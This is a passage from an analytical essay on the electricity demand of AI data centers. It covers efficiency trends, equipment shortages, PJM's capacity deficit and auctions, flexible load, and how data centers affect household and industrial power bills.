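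The figures closest to Borenstein's are global and start later. The IEA says in one passage that internet traffic has grown 20-fold since 2010, and in another that it has grown 25-fold. It estimates that data centers worldwide used 200 TWh in 2015 and between 240 and 340 TWh in 2022. Koomey and colleagues found that data centers' electricity use grew little from 2010 to 2018. Borenstein may have had these or similar numbers in mind. If so, his lesson about efficiency is sound, but it comes from the 2010s.

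The figure fits the United States less well. Berkeley Lab earlier estimated that electricity use by US data centers tripled from 58 TWh in 2014 to 176 TWh in 2023. The lab has since slightly lowered its figures for the most recent years, but not nearly enough to change this.

Internet traffic is also a poor measure of computing, because streaming a film moves a lot of data but requires fairly little calculation. The IEA's count of data center workloads is a better measure. It rose from 180 million in 2015 to 800 million in 2022, an increase of about 4.4 times, while electricity use rose by 20 to 70 percent. Electricity use per workload therefore fell by 60 to 75 percent, a large drop but much smaller than the twentyfold figure suggests.

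### Why efficiency stopped keeping up

Data centers' electricity use depends on how much computing people want and how much energy each computation takes. If demand for computing grows faster than efficiency, electricity use rises even as chips improve.

Koomey and colleagues found that the energy efficiency of computers running at full output doubled about every 1.6 years until 2000 and every 2.6 years afterward. Over a decade, the old pace gives a 76-fold improvement and the new one only 14-fold. Computing could grow by 54 percent a year at the old pace without using more electricity, but by only 31 percent at the new one.

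The industry also made one-time energy savings in the 2010s. Many companies had kept their own servers in small, badly cooled rooms, where the machines sat idle much of the time. They moved their work to large cloud data centers run by companies such as Amazon and Google, which kept servers busier and used less energy for cooling. Mytton argues in *AI data center energy in 2026* that this move was the biggest source of savings and is now largely used up, because AI companies start out in efficient buildings.

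A large saving from better cooling can be made only once. Suppose an old server room uses 2 kilowatt-hours in total for every 1 that reaches the computers. Moving the same computers to a building that uses 1.1 would cut electricity use by 45 percent. After that, even perfect cooling would save only another 9 percent.

AI then added a new kind of demand. The specialized servers that run it do more per unit of electricity than ordinary ones, but they also made new tasks possible, according to an IEA analysis that REGlobal republished. As a result, demand for computing grew faster than efficiency. Smith and colleagues estimate that the number of servers in the United States rose from 16.3 million in 2018, almost all of them conventional, to 30.9 million in 2024, of which 4.2 million had AI chips.

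Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together more than doubled their electricity use between 2017 and 2021, to about 72 TWh, according to the IEA. The world total for data centers stayed almost flat because use in small server rooms was falling, which could offset the growth only while there were enough of those rooms left to close.

Some forecasters failed to foresee the recent rise in demand. Around 2023, the IEA's analysts thought total data center use would probably keep growing moderately for the next few years, though they expected AI to push it up. In early 2025, Koomey and colleagues treated EPRI's highest published scenario, which put data centers at about 8 percent of US electricity in 2030, as an extreme case. Berkeley's low case is now 9.5 percent. The skeptics had good reason to doubt the high forecasts, having watched people overestimate computing's electricity use for 25 years.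 But a long record of flat demand was no more reliable a guide to future demand than the Northwest's long record of growth had been.

(Nvidia, which sells most of the chips in question, paid for the Koomey report. Its interest could cut either way, since it benefits both from strong demand for AI and from public calm about the electricity.)

### DeepSeek and the price of computing

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek announced an AI model that could compete with the best American ones, and said the model had needed a fraction of the computing power investors had assumed necessary. Shares in chip makers and power producers fell sharply. The reasoning was that if good models needed fewer chips, they would also need fewer data centers and less electricity. On January 27 CleanTechnica (2025) illustrated the idea with an AI-generated picture of a drooping spike labeled "AI Electricity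 Demand".

Borenstein was right that the selloff showed doubt among investors, but it was brief. It also isn't evidence that the forecasts are too high, because share prices depend on expected profits, and a chip maker can lose profits to a competitor while total demand for computing keeps rising.

The usual reply to the efficiency argument is that people use more of something when it gets cheaper. Economists call this a rebound, or the Jevons paradox if total use ends up higher than before. Whether electricity use rises or falls depends on how strongly customers respond to the price. Suppose a new method halves the price of an AI answer and the electricity needed to produce it. If people then ask for 1.4 times as many answers, electricity use falls by 30 percent. If they ask for twice as many, it stays the same, and if they ask for 2.8 times as many, it rises by 40 percent.

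Koomey and colleagues think people apply the paradox to computing too freely, because electricity is only one of the costs and saving it doesn't lower the price by much. Shane Greenstein, a Harvard business professor, gave figures at the 2026 Aspen forum that can be used to test this. According to Daneman, he said a 150 MW data center can cost $2 billion to $4 billion for the building and $3 billion to $15 billion for the servers and other hardware, plus $500 million a year to operate.

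If the building lasts 20 years and the hardware five, the data center costs about $1.2 billion to $3.7 billion a year before interest. At full power all year, it would use about 1.3 TWh of electricity, which costs about $92 million at $70 per megawatt-hour. Electricity is between 2.5 and 8 percent of the total cost. A chip with the same price and performance that used half the electricity would make computing only 1 to 4 percent cheaper, and it's hard to imagine customers doubling their use in response.

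DeepSeek's savings, however, came from a method that needs fewer computations. Such a method saves hardware as well as electricity, so it can cut the total price. Koomey's objection is therefore a good argument against the claim that efficient chips must raise electricity use, but it is much weaker when applied to better software and training methods, the kind of progress that alarmed investors.

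So far, AI companies have used gains in chip efficiency to do more computing. Arman Shehabi of Berkeley Lab, in slides published by the Environmental Law Institute, calls this rebound high and says more efficient chips currently lead straight to larger models. Koomey and colleagues agree that this has happened so far, but they expect costs to matter more once companies have to earn money from AI, and they don't think anyone knows whether ever larger models will still be worth paying for.

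Electricity use kept rising after the selloff. Data centers worldwide used 17 percent more electricity in 2025, while overall electricity use grew 3 percent, according to IEA figures in the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. In the United States the increase was about 22 percent. This rules out the simplest version of the argument, that cheaper models quickly reduce demand. It doesn't prove that cheaper models caused the growth. Companies had ordered many of the chips and started many of the buildings before DeepSeek's announcement, and they might have used even more electricity without the cheaper models.

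The early 2000s are the best precedent for expecting demand to level off. Data centers' electricity use doubled in five years, the industry looked for waste to cut, and growth slowed by 2010 and then nearly stopped. AI companies now have a similar reason to economize, because many of them can't get enough power. But the earlier savings came largely from fixing badly run server rooms. This time, slower growth would have to come from more efficient chips or software, or from a limit to how much AI people want to use.

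## Whether the grid can supply the demand that remains

Unless demand for AI levels off soon, utilities will need new power plants, substations and lines to serve it. Borenstein said at Aspen that they can't get enough equipment to build these in the next three years. The evidence supports him on gas turbines and large transformers, but equipment is only part of the problem for power lines.

### Gas turbines

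GE Vernova, one of the three main makers of large gas turbines, is selling delivery slots for 2032, according to *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%* (Ehsan, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026, it shipped 5 GW of turbines and signed orders and reservations for 11 GW. GE Vernova (2026) reported that its total under contract had reached 122 GW, and it expects at least 130 GW by the end of the year.

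The company can make about 20 GW of turbines a year, so 122 GW would take roughly six years. It plans to reach 30 GW a year by 2030, but an analyst at BNP Paribas said this would depend on firm future orders, according to Jaffe (2026), in *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*. Siemens Energy, which had a backlog of 69 GW in August, quotes a shorter wait of about three years.

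GE Vernova expects the price per kilowatt of its 2026 orders to be about 50 percent higher than in 2025. Whole power plants also cost more. EnergyNow (2026) reports BloombergNEF's finding that the average combined-cycle plant, the more efficient type of gas plant, cost $2,157 per kilowatt in 2025, up from less than $1,500 in 2023. IEEFA's *The Misguided Stampede To Build Gas Power Plants* (2026) puts the newest proposals at $2,500 or more. IEEFA opposes the rush to build gas plants, but E3 (2026), which isn't campaigning against it, expects about the same median cost for plants opening in 2030.

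Turbine order books can be inflated in the same way as grid queues. GridLab (2026) says that all three manufacturers require a fee to reserve a place on the production line. A developer may pay it before deciding whether to build, so some of GE Vernova's 122 GW may never become turbines.

The shortage probably doesn't depend on those doubtful orders, though. Only about 20 percent of GE Vernova's gas customers are buying for data centers. Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, said data centers had taken so much capacity that other buyers postponed their decisions. If data center developers canceled, some of those buyers would probably take their slots.

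A turbine is also only one part of a plant, and GridLab says in a report filed with PJM that companies often can't bring new combined-cycle plants online before 2030 or 2031. Marshall (2026) reports in *Cost of building US gas plants spikes 66%, report says* that the time needed to bring a gas plant online rose 23 percent between 2023 and 2025. A large gas plant that nobody has ordered yet is therefore unlikely to supply power within Borenstein's three years.

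### Transformers, lines and workers

New power plants and new data centers both need transformers, which raise or lower voltage. In a Wood Mackenzie survey from the second quarter of 2025, the average wait was 128 weeks for a large power transformer and 144 weeks for the type that connects a generator to the grid. According to Power Magazine, which reported the survey, power transformer prices had risen 77 percent since 2019.

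By May 2026 the wait for high-capacity units was as long as four years, according to pv magazine (2026). That is a maximum, so it doesn't show that the average wait had grown. *The IEA Weighs in*, currentclimatedp's newsletter summary of the IEA's 2026 findings, gives waits of two to three years for transformers and five for gas turbines. Siemens Energy plans to expand its transformer manufacturing capacity by 50 percent, but only by 2030 (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*).

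Transmission lines take even longer. Powell and colleagues estimate five to ten years, including design and construction. Much of the delay comes from choosing a route and getting permits, which more factories would not speed up.

New power plants also have to wait for a grid connection, usually for four or five years, according to Canary Media. The wait matters most for solar farms and batteries, which don't need gas turbines and could otherwise add supply quickly. Solar and batteries helped keep Texas prices low during the record demand of summer 2026. But they also need transformers, and batteries can supply power for only a limited number of hours before recharging.

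Skilled labor is harder to measure than equipment, which has factory orders to count. EnergyNow describes a rush for skilled workers as companies plan new gas plants. Data center builders need many of the same trades, so building data centers faster can slow construction of the power plants meant to supply them.

The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that a type of memory essential to AI chips is scarce and will probably remain so through at least the end of 2027. This shortage reduces the pressure on the grid because a data center without chips needs little power. The agency thinks such bottlenecks make the most aggressive near-term demand scenarios less likely, even though investment is booming.

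### How short PJM would be

PJM projects that its surplus of generating capacity will become a deficit of nearly 27 GW by 2035, according to the University of Chicago. Data centers account for about 94 percent of the demand growth PJM forecasts. The deficit should already account for the plants PJM expects to open and close, so the remaining question is how much it would shrink if fewer data centers were built than forecast.

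That depends on how much data center growth the forecast includes. PJM expects large loads to add about 35 GW between 2026 and 2031. If total demand then rises in a straight line to PJM's forecast for 2046, data centers will have added about 47 GW by 2035. The table uses both figures, holds the supply of power constant, and reduces the 27 GW deficit by the demand of the data centers that fail to appear.

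| Share of forecast data center growth that appears | If the forecast contains 35 GW | If the forecast contains 47 GW |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27 GW short | 27 GW short |
| Two-thirds | 15 GW short | 11 GW short |
| Half | 10 GW short | 4 GW short |
| One-fifth | 1 GW to spare | 11 GW to spare |

PJM would still be short of supply if half of the forecast growth in demand appeared, but not if only a fifth did. The deficit disappears when the share of growth that appears falls to 23 percent in the first case and 43 percent in the second.

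A fifth is a very low share for a forecast that PJM has already vetted. Exelon estimated that 22 percent of its pipeline would materialize, but it was counting projects before any such discount. The earlier comparison with Berkeley Lab suggested that utilities' national forecasts were a third to a half too high, so between two-thirds and three-quarters of the growth would be real. Martucci reports that Goldman Sachs has predicted that only 50 to 60 percent of planned data center capacity will come online. PJM would be short of supply even if that share applied to its vetted forecast.

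The supply side of the calculation is less reliable. A turbine ordered in 2027 could have been running for several years by 2035, so the 27 GW deficit is a warning about what happens if companies order too few plants, not evidence that they can't order enough.

Borenstein's claim concerns a much shorter period, in which the rate of construction matters more. PJM forecasts that large loads will grow by about 7 GW a year until 2031. If gas plants alone supplied that growth, they would need about a fifth of the turbines that GE Vernova and Siemens Energy can currently make for the whole world. Both companies have already sold most of their output for those years. PJM can also get some power from solar farms, batteries and old plants that stay open longer, but it would need a great deal from them.

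### Cutting use at the busiest hours

Grids are short of power only when demand is near its peak. If a grid can supply 100 GW and demand exceeds 90 GW for 40 hours a year, it can serve another 10 GW of data centers in the other 8,720 hours without new power plants. If the data centers agree to cut their use during those 40 hours, the utility may be able to connect them years earlier.

Borenstein made this argument in April 2025, sixteen months before his Aspen talk, in a post titled "Can Data Centers Flex Their Power Demand?" Energy Central's *Can Data Centers Flex Their Demand?* describes the argument in detail. He questioned the common belief that data centers are so expensive that they must always run at full capacity. Some of their work, such as answering users' queries, must happen immediately, but operators can delay training AI models or move it to another site.

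Borenstein thought data center operators lacked the incentive, more than the technical means, to use less power when supply is tight. Electricity makes up 40 to 70 percent of a data center's operating costs, he wrote, and its wholesale price can rise more than tenfold or twentyfold in the tightest hours. Operators who paid that price would have a strong reason to cut back, but many pay their utility the same rate at all hours. He proposed prices that follow the wholesale market, with an extra charge for customers who want protection from spikes.

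Price spikes may be a weaker incentive for AI data centers than Borenstein suggested, because operating costs exclude the cost of the servers. At the costs Shane Greenstein gave at Aspen, a 150 MW data center must earn roughly $900 to $2,800 for every megawatt-hour it uses to break even. If electricity normally costs $70 per megawatt-hour, a tenfold spike raises it to $700 and a twentyfold spike to $1,400. Only a data center near the low end of the break-even range would gain by giving up work at those prices. Delaying work costs less than losing it, but the operator needs idle servers later to catch up.

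An earlier connection is a much stronger incentive. Cutting annual electricity use by 0.5 percent equals shutting down for about 44 hours each year. A developer who accepts that cut and opens a year sooner gains 8,760 hours of operation, enough to make up for 200 years of cuts.

The 0.5 percent figure comes from *Rethinking Load Growth*, a 2025 study by Tyler Norris and three colleagues at Duke University. According to Latitude Media's *The potential for flexible data centers*, they estimated that the existing US grid could supply up to 98 GW of new load if that load cut its annual use by 0.5 percent to avoid adding to system peaks. That is slightly more than the 91 GW that utilities' forecasts imply data centers will add by 2030.

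The estimate assumes that the new customers cut back in every hour when they would otherwise raise the peak. A national total also can't show whether the lines near a particular site have spare capacity. Flexible data centers may still have to wait for a transformer or a new line, even where the region has plenty of power.

*Making room for data centers without derailing the energy transition* (Salata Institute, 2026) describes another study, in which location reduced the benefit of flexible use. Le Xie, an engineer at Harvard, and his colleagues simulated a grid the size of Texas's and looked for sites that could take a data center of 1 or 2 GW. Flexible use increased the number of suitable sites by only 9 to 21 percent. The researchers think choosing sites in advance could cut connection times from 5–8 years to 12–18 months, but they have not tested this on a real grid.

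Mytton makes the most direct criticism of the Duke study, on commercial grounds. *If only data centers would participate in demand response* argues that operators are unlikely to adopt flexible use in any meaningful way, even if it is appealing in theory. Data centers sell reliability, and a company that rents servers to others can't easily switch them off. Mytton's prediction looks less likely to hold than it did in 2025, because Martucci reports that developers are now embracing flexibility in response to delays. But few results are available yet, and BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), published in November, found most policies for speeding up connections too new to evaluate.

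Moving work between regions could avoid some of the conflict with customers. Chris Dunlap, a graduate student at the University of Chicago, studied 200 hours when the grid in northern Illinois was under stress. In 198 of them, at least one other US grid region was operating normally. The two exceptions came during a cold snap in January 2024 that affected much of the continent. Dunlap estimates that data centers that mainly answer users' queries could commit to varying about 40 percent of their electricity demand by moving work and reducing power on site.

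At 40 percent, flexible use in PJM could offset 9 to 13 GW of a shortage of 11 to 15 GW if two-thirds of the forecast data centers are built. This is close to a best case, because it requires every data center to be as flexible as the ones Dunlap had in mind, and it requires both spare servers and spare electricity elsewhere. If many operators moved their work to the same region at once, they could cause a shortage there.

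### Gas plants at the data center

Other developers plan to generate their own power, either permanently or until they can connect to the grid. In an IEA presentation, *Key questions on energy and AI*, Kauf (2026) puts the pipeline of on-site gas projects for US data centers at 47 GW. The IEA's satellite tracking suggests that developers have started clearing land or building for about a fifth of such projects. The IEA expects on-site gas plants to supply data centers with around 15 to 27 GW by 2030, mostly in the United States.

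These plants avoid the wait for transmission lines, but developers still have to wait for turbines. A data center without a grid connection also needs spare generators in case one fails or demand suddenly rises. The IEA calculates that developers have to build 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data center uses, or 1.3 to 1.7 GW for a 1 GW data center. On-site generation can therefore make the turbine shortage worse for everyone else.

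On-site generation also makes future demand on the grid harder to forecast. BloombergNEF says that developers intend many on-site plants to be temporary, but may find it cheaper to keep running them after they get a grid connection. A utility with a 1 GW request from one of these developers could eventually have to supply all of that power or almost none. It might also have to keep 1 GW available as backup for a customer that normally generates its own electricity.

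If gas became expensive, several data centers that generate their own power with gas might switch to the grid within months, far faster than a utility could build capacity for them. But a data center that keeps its generators is easier for the utility to connect, because it can run them during the grid's busiest hours and continue computing.

On-site plants also complicate the evidence that queues are inflated. A developer can open a data center with its own power plant and leave its grid request pending for years. Anyone comparing the queue with the power customers draw from the grid would count that request as unbuilt, even though the data center is already running.

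## How data center demand affects other customers' bills

Until new power plants open, data centers compete with other customers for the output of existing plants. Borenstein estimated at Aspen that this had already raised retail prices in PJM by 2 to 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 10 to 20 percent. Some of that increase comes from data centers already running, and some from forecasts of data centers that don't exist yet.

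### Energy, capacity and wires

Data centers can affect other customers' bills through the wholesale price of energy, the price of capacity, and the cost of the wires and plants that utilities build to serve data centers. Energy is the electricity itself, which utilities and other retailers buy hour by hour. When demand rises, PJM runs more expensive plants, and the most expensive one it needs generally sets the price for every buyer. A data center raises the energy price in this way only while it is running.

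Capacity is a commitment to have a plant available in a future year, and PJM pays for it separately from energy. PJM buys capacity in advance to meet forecast demand, so a planned data center can raise the capacity price long before it opens.

When a utility builds a substation or line for a data center, it recovers the cost over decades through rates that regulators approve. If the data center doesn't cover that cost, other customers do. *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025), a paper from Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, argues that data center costs can end up in other customers' bills because federal and state regulators use different methods to divide transmission costs. It also warns that utilities may be charging customers for transmission lines nobody needs, which could happen if a utility builds for a duplicate request.

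The company Monitoring Analytics acts as PJM's independent market monitor and tracks what wholesale power costs there. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) gives these figures per megawatt-hour:

| | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | $49.21 | $72.68 | $23.47 |
| Capacity | $6.39 | $19.61 | $13.22 |
| Transmission | $18.82 | $19.88 | $1.06 |
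| Other | $1.73 | $2.32 | $0.59 |
| Total | $76.16 | $114.50 | $38.34 |

Ten dollars per megawatt-hour is 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, so the total rose by 3.8 cents per kilowatt-hour in a year. Transmission added little to that increase, but the lines that utilities are planning for data centers will raise customers' costs later. The table leaves out the cost of the local distribution grid, which is a large part of most household bills.

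### How a forecast raises the capacity price

To work out how much capacity to buy, PJM starts with its forecast of peak demand for a delivery year (June to May) and adds a reserve, currently 20 percent. Because every plant is sometimes unavailable, PJM counts each one at less than its full size, depending on how reliable that type of plant is when supply is tight.

Plant owners then offer their capacity at a price, and so do companies that can get customers to cut their use at peak times. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first. It compares them with a demand curve, a schedule that allows a higher price when supply is short and a lower one when supply is plentiful. The point where the offers meet the curve sets one price, which every accepted seller receives, including those who would have taken much less. Utilities and retailers pay according to how much their customers use at peak times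 and pass the cost on to them.

This example uses invented numbers and leaves out the reserve. PJM needs 100 GW and can get it for $50 per megawatt-day. It then adds 2 GW of planned data centers to the forecast, and the next available plants cost $250. PJM must then pay $250 for all 102 GW, so the annual cost rises from $1.8 billion to $9.3 billion. The data centers pay only $183 million of that if they open, while everyone else pays an extra $7.3 billion.

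PJM usually holds its main auction more than three years before the delivery year, but it held the latest one about 23 months ahead. If a data center in the forecast opens late or never opens, customers still pay the price its expected demand helped set. PJM can adjust its purchases in smaller auctions closer to the delivery year, but these don't change the price of the capacity it has already bought.

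The forecast peak used in the 2027/28 auction was about 5,250 MW higher than in the previous one, and data centers accounted for nearly 5,100 MW of the increase, according to the American Public Power Association. PJM vets the requests behind such increases, but a duplicate request that it missed would raise demand in the auction as much as a real project.

PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives the prices below and PJM's estimates of what they would have been without a cap. The last column shows the data center demand that Monitoring Analytics found in each forecast.

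| Delivery year | Price per megawatt-day | Estimated price without a cap | Total | Data centers in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | No cap | $2.2 billion | Not given |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | No cap | $14.7 billion | 7.9 GW |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $388.57 | $16.1 billion | 12.0 GW |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $529.80 | $16.4 billion | 17.1 GW |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $554.72 | $16.4 billion | 21.5 GW |

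PJM and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, agreed on the cap after the price rose ninefold in one auction. S&P Global (2026) reported that PJM's board decided in February 2026 to extend the cap to cover the latest auction and the next one. PJM estimates that the latest auction would have cost $13.3 billion more without the cap. The totals in the table are somewhat higher than what customers pay, because some utilities own plants or have contracts that protect them from the auction price.

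The latest auction left PJM 6.8 GW short of its target even at the maximum price. PJM would therefore have smaller reserves if something went wrong in 2028, though blackouts aren't certain. New and upgraded plants supplied only 525 MW of the 138 GW that PJM bought, so nearly all the money will go to existing plants. Higher payments may keep some old plants open, but so far they have brought little new supply.

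PJM says a cap can reduce investment. According to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), PJM has also said that its market can't secure enough supply because it guarantees a price for only one year.

### How much of the capacity cost comes from data centers

Monitoring Analytics attributes $6.3 billion, or 38 percent, of the latest auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centers. Over the last four auctions, it attributes $29.4 billion to them, or 46 percent of the total. It calculates these amounts by comparing the actual result with what the auction would have cost if the forecast had included no data centers.

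The monitor's percentages are easy to misread because it reports them in two ways. In its annual report for 2025, Monitoring Analytics (2026) says data centers raised the cost of the 2026/27 auction by $7.3 billion, or 82 percent over what it would have been without them. That $7.3 billion is about 45 percent of the auction's $16.1 billion total cost.

Data centers' share fell from 45 to 38 percent between that auction and the latest one, even though forecast data center demand nearly doubled. The cap is probably the reason, because it limits how much demand can raise the price. If the latest auction would have cost about $10 billion without data centers and $29.7 billion without a cap, data centers would account for about two-thirds of the uncapped total.

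The most important objection to the monitor's method is that it doesn't divide the cost among several causes. Suppose a region loses 2 GW of old power plants in the same year that it gains 2 GW of data centers, and either change alone would have left the price low. Taking the data centers out of the calculation removes the whole price increase, but so does putting the old plants back. The method would therefore attribute the whole increase to whichever cause was being studied.

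E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) examined the jump in capacity costs between the 2024/25 and 2025/26 auctions. According to Energy Central, it attributed around half of the increase to load growth, mostly from data centers, and the rest to plant closures, changes in market rules and other limits on supply. The finding is fairly unfavorable to data centers, even though the Data Center Coalition paid for the study.

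PJM's figures support the view that its rules mattered. In the 2025/26 auction, PJM began counting each plant's contribution more strictly. The full capacity of the plants and other resources on offer rose by 17 GW, partly because Dominion's territory rejoined the auction, but the amount PJM counted fell by 13 GW. The 13 GW drop exaggerates the loss of supply, because PJM also recalculated its target in the new units. Even with that adjustment, the auctions before and after the change are not fully comparable.

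In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) put most of the blame on PJM. They and their colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis rebuilt the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs. They estimate that errors in PJM's model cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Only subscribers can see their method, so outsiders can't easily check it. Their $12 billion also overlaps with the monitor's $29.4 billion, because a mistake in the model costs more when demand is high.

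Inflated forecasts could also account for part of the cost. Participants in discussions organized by Columbia University in 2025 and 2026 said PJM's auctions had reflected expected demand that was perhaps two to three times too high. Correcting such an error would not reduce the cost proportionally, though. The latest auction was so short of supply that PJM could probably have cut 3 or 4 GW from the forecast without bringing the price below the cap.

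Despite these objections, there is strong evidence that data centers significantly affected PJM's capacity prices. The monitor and an industry-funded consultancy both find that data centers were a major cause, and almost all of the forecast demand growth in the 2027/28 auction came from them. Exactly how much they contributed to prices is much less certain.

### Is 2 to 3 cents right?

In its report on Borenstein's estimate, Broadband Breakfast calls PJM an 11-state market. PJM serves all or parts of 13 states and the District of Columbia, according to Power Magazine. It's unclear whether Borenstein or the reporter made the mistake, but it doesn't affect the estimate.

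His two ranges are consistent if 2 cents is a 10 percent increase and 3 cents is a 20 percent increase. Electricity would then have cost about 20 cents per kilowatt-hour before the increase in the first case and 15 cents in the second. Those prices are realistic, since the average US household paid 18.31 cents in July 2026, according to preliminary federal figures in EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026).

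The monitor's figures are the best comparison for Borenstein's estimate. It calculated that data centers added $11.11 per megawatt-hour, or 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, to PJM's wholesale costs in the first half of 2026 through capacity prices alone. Including July, the figure was $10.48 per megawatt-hour, or 9 percent of the wholesale cost, Utility Dive (2026) reported. Neither figure includes data centers' effect on energy prices or transmission costs, which would have to add another 1 to 2 cents per kilowatt-hour to match Borenstein's estimate.

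Energy costs in PJM rose by about 2.3 cents between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, but much of the increase had causes other than data centers. In the first quarter, fuel and other consumables accounted for 42 percent of the increase in energy prices, and penalty prices that apply when transmission lines reach their limits accounted for another 28 percent, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive* (2026). If those percentages held for the half-year and data centers caused the rest of the increase, they would have added about 0.7 cents. Including capacity costs would bring the total to 1.8 cents.

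This rough calculation could be too low. Data centers can make PJM use plants with higher fuel costs and can overload lines. They had also already affected prices by early 2025, so a comparison with that year misses part of their effect. Households also pay more per kilowatt-hour for capacity than the average customer because they use a lot of their power at peak times. But the calculation could also be too high, because data centers probably didn't cause all of the increase that fuel and full lines didn't.

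An increase of about 2 cents is therefore plausible, but 3 cents would be hard to support with the monitor's figures. Boswall and colleagues put the total recent rise in PJM residents' bills at about 20 percent. If Borenstein's upper estimate were right, data centers would account for all of it.

PJM's own estimate for one auction was much smaller. It expected the 2026/27 result to raise some customers' bills by 1.5 to 5 percent, according to Energy Central's *PJM's Latest Capacity Auction*. But that increase was on top of the previous year's price, which was already nine times the 2024/25 price.

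National studies also find smaller effects. Researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania estimated that data centers added between 2020 and 2025 raised residential prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour at the utilities they studied (reported in Nordqvist, 2026, *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*). The MIT paper that EconoTimes covered found a 2.1 percent increase in residential rates. By contrast, EPRI's *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) estimated that from 2015 to 2024, doubling data center capacity lowered residential prices by roughly 4 percent.

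The last column below applies each estimate to a household that uses 800 kilowatt-hours a month. For the two studies that give percentages, it uses the July national price.

| Estimate | Area and period | Effect on price | Effect on monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borenstein | PJM, by August 2026 | 2 to 3 cents more | $16 to $24 more |
| Monitoring Analytics, capacity only | PJM, first half of 2026 | 1.1 cents more | $9 more |
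| MIT | United States | 2.1 percent more | $3 more |
| Harvard and Pennsylvania | Selected US utilities, 2020–2025 | 0.17 cents more | $1.40 more |
| EPRI | United States, 2015–2024 | 4 percent less for each doubling | $6 less for each doubling |

These estimates conflict less than they appear to. PJM customers started paying the much higher capacity prices in June 2025. EPRI's data end before then, and the Harvard and Pennsylvania data include only the first few months of higher prices. National averages also combine PJM with regions that still had spare power, so a household in Ohio could be paying considerably more because of data centers while the average American household pays almost nothing extra.

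### Factories and households

Borenstein also said that industrial customers may bear more of the cost than households. According to Broadband Breakfast, he reasoned that data centers connect directly to the transmission grid and don't help pay for the distribution grid, which leaves other industrial users with a larger share of rising wholesale prices. The conclusion doesn't follow, because data centers still buy their own energy and capacity even if they don't pay for distribution.

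A better version of the argument is based on what each customer's bill covers. Transmission lines carry power over long distances at high voltage, and nearly all customers help pay for them. The distribution grid carries the power from there to homes and small businesses. A large factory connected to the transmission grid uses little or none of the distribution grid, so it pays much less per kilowatt-hour than they do. Wholesale costs therefore make up a larger share of its bill, and the same increase in cents per kilowatt-hour raises its rate by a larger percentage.

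The example below uses invented prices in cents per kilowatt-hour and adds 2 cents to wholesale costs for both customers:

| | Household | Factory |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and capacity | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| Transmission | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Distribution and other costs | 7.0 | 0.5 |
| Price before the increase | 18.0 | 9.0 |
| Price after the increase | 20.0 | 11.0 |
| Percentage increase | 11% | 22% |
| Monthly use | 800 kWh | 1 million kWh |
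| Monthly bill before | $144 | $90,000 |
| Monthly bill after | $160 | $110,000 |

The factory also competes with companies in other regions and countries that may not face the same increase. A household doesn't have competitors, though $16 a month can matter a great deal to a poor family.

Higher capacity prices affect the two customers differently than higher energy prices do. At $325 per megawatt-day, a customer pays about $119,000 a year for each megawatt it draws at the system's peak. A group of households whose average use is 40 percent of its draw at that peak pays 3.4 cents per kilowatt-hour for capacity, while a factory that averages 80 percent pays 1.7 cents. Each charge is 19 percent of that customer's starting price in the table. Borenstein's claim is therefore more convincing for energy prices than for capacity prices.

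Large customers can also reduce their share of peak costs by using less power during the few hours used to calculate it. Harvard ELI points out that data centers can do this, which increases other customers' transmission and wholesale charges. The practice helps the grid if it avoids the need for new equipment, but it only shifts costs to other customers if the equipment already exists.

State regulators decide how to divide many of a utility's costs among households, businesses and industry. Utilities are supposed to charge each group for the costs it causes, but "there's no objective method for allocating these costs", Ari Peskoe of Harvard said on the podcast Volts. A new power plant serves everybody, so regulators could divide its cost by total use, by use during peak demand or in some other way, and each method favors some customers over others.

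The Harvard and Pennsylvania study gives the most direct evidence for Borenstein's claim. It found that data centers raised industrial prices by $5.40 per megawatt-hour, more than three times the residential increase. Industrial customers generally pay lower prices, so the gap would be even larger in percentage terms.

Residential electricity prices have nevertheless risen faster overall. *Drivers of Electricity Prices and Load Growth in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Arent and Sandalow, 2026), a summary of the Columbia discussions, reports increases of roughly 27 percent for households and 19 percent for commercial and industrial customers from 2019 to 2024. These figures include every cause, especially spending on distribution, which large customers mostly avoid paying for. Data centers may well have hurt industry more than households, even though household prices rose more overall.

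### When new demand lowers rates

Columbia held three discussions in New York, Washington and Austin between December 2025 and March 2026 with regulators, utility executives, academics and people from technology companies. Participants concluded that large loads had not been a main cause of rising electricity prices. They pointed instead to storm damage, wildfire prevention, aging grids, more expensive equipment and natural gas prices. Adjusted for inflation, the average national electricity price was about the same in 2024 as in 2019, but it rose faster than inflation over the following year.

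Google's charitable arm supported the series, and some participants had an interest in defending data centers. But they also identified PJM as an exception, where expected data center demand combined with a shortage of power plants had sharply raised capacity prices. Their conclusion is compatible with Borenstein's estimate, which covered only PJM. EEI, the trade group for investor-owned utilities, makes the same exception in *New Analysis Finds US Electricity Rates Have Remained Stable*, as does a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study that E3 cites.

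Participants also said that prices had generally risen least in the states where demand grew fastest. Data center developers may choose places where electricity is cheap, so this pattern alone doesn't show that growth keeps prices down. EPRI tried to correct for that choice in its study and still found that data centers lowered prices.

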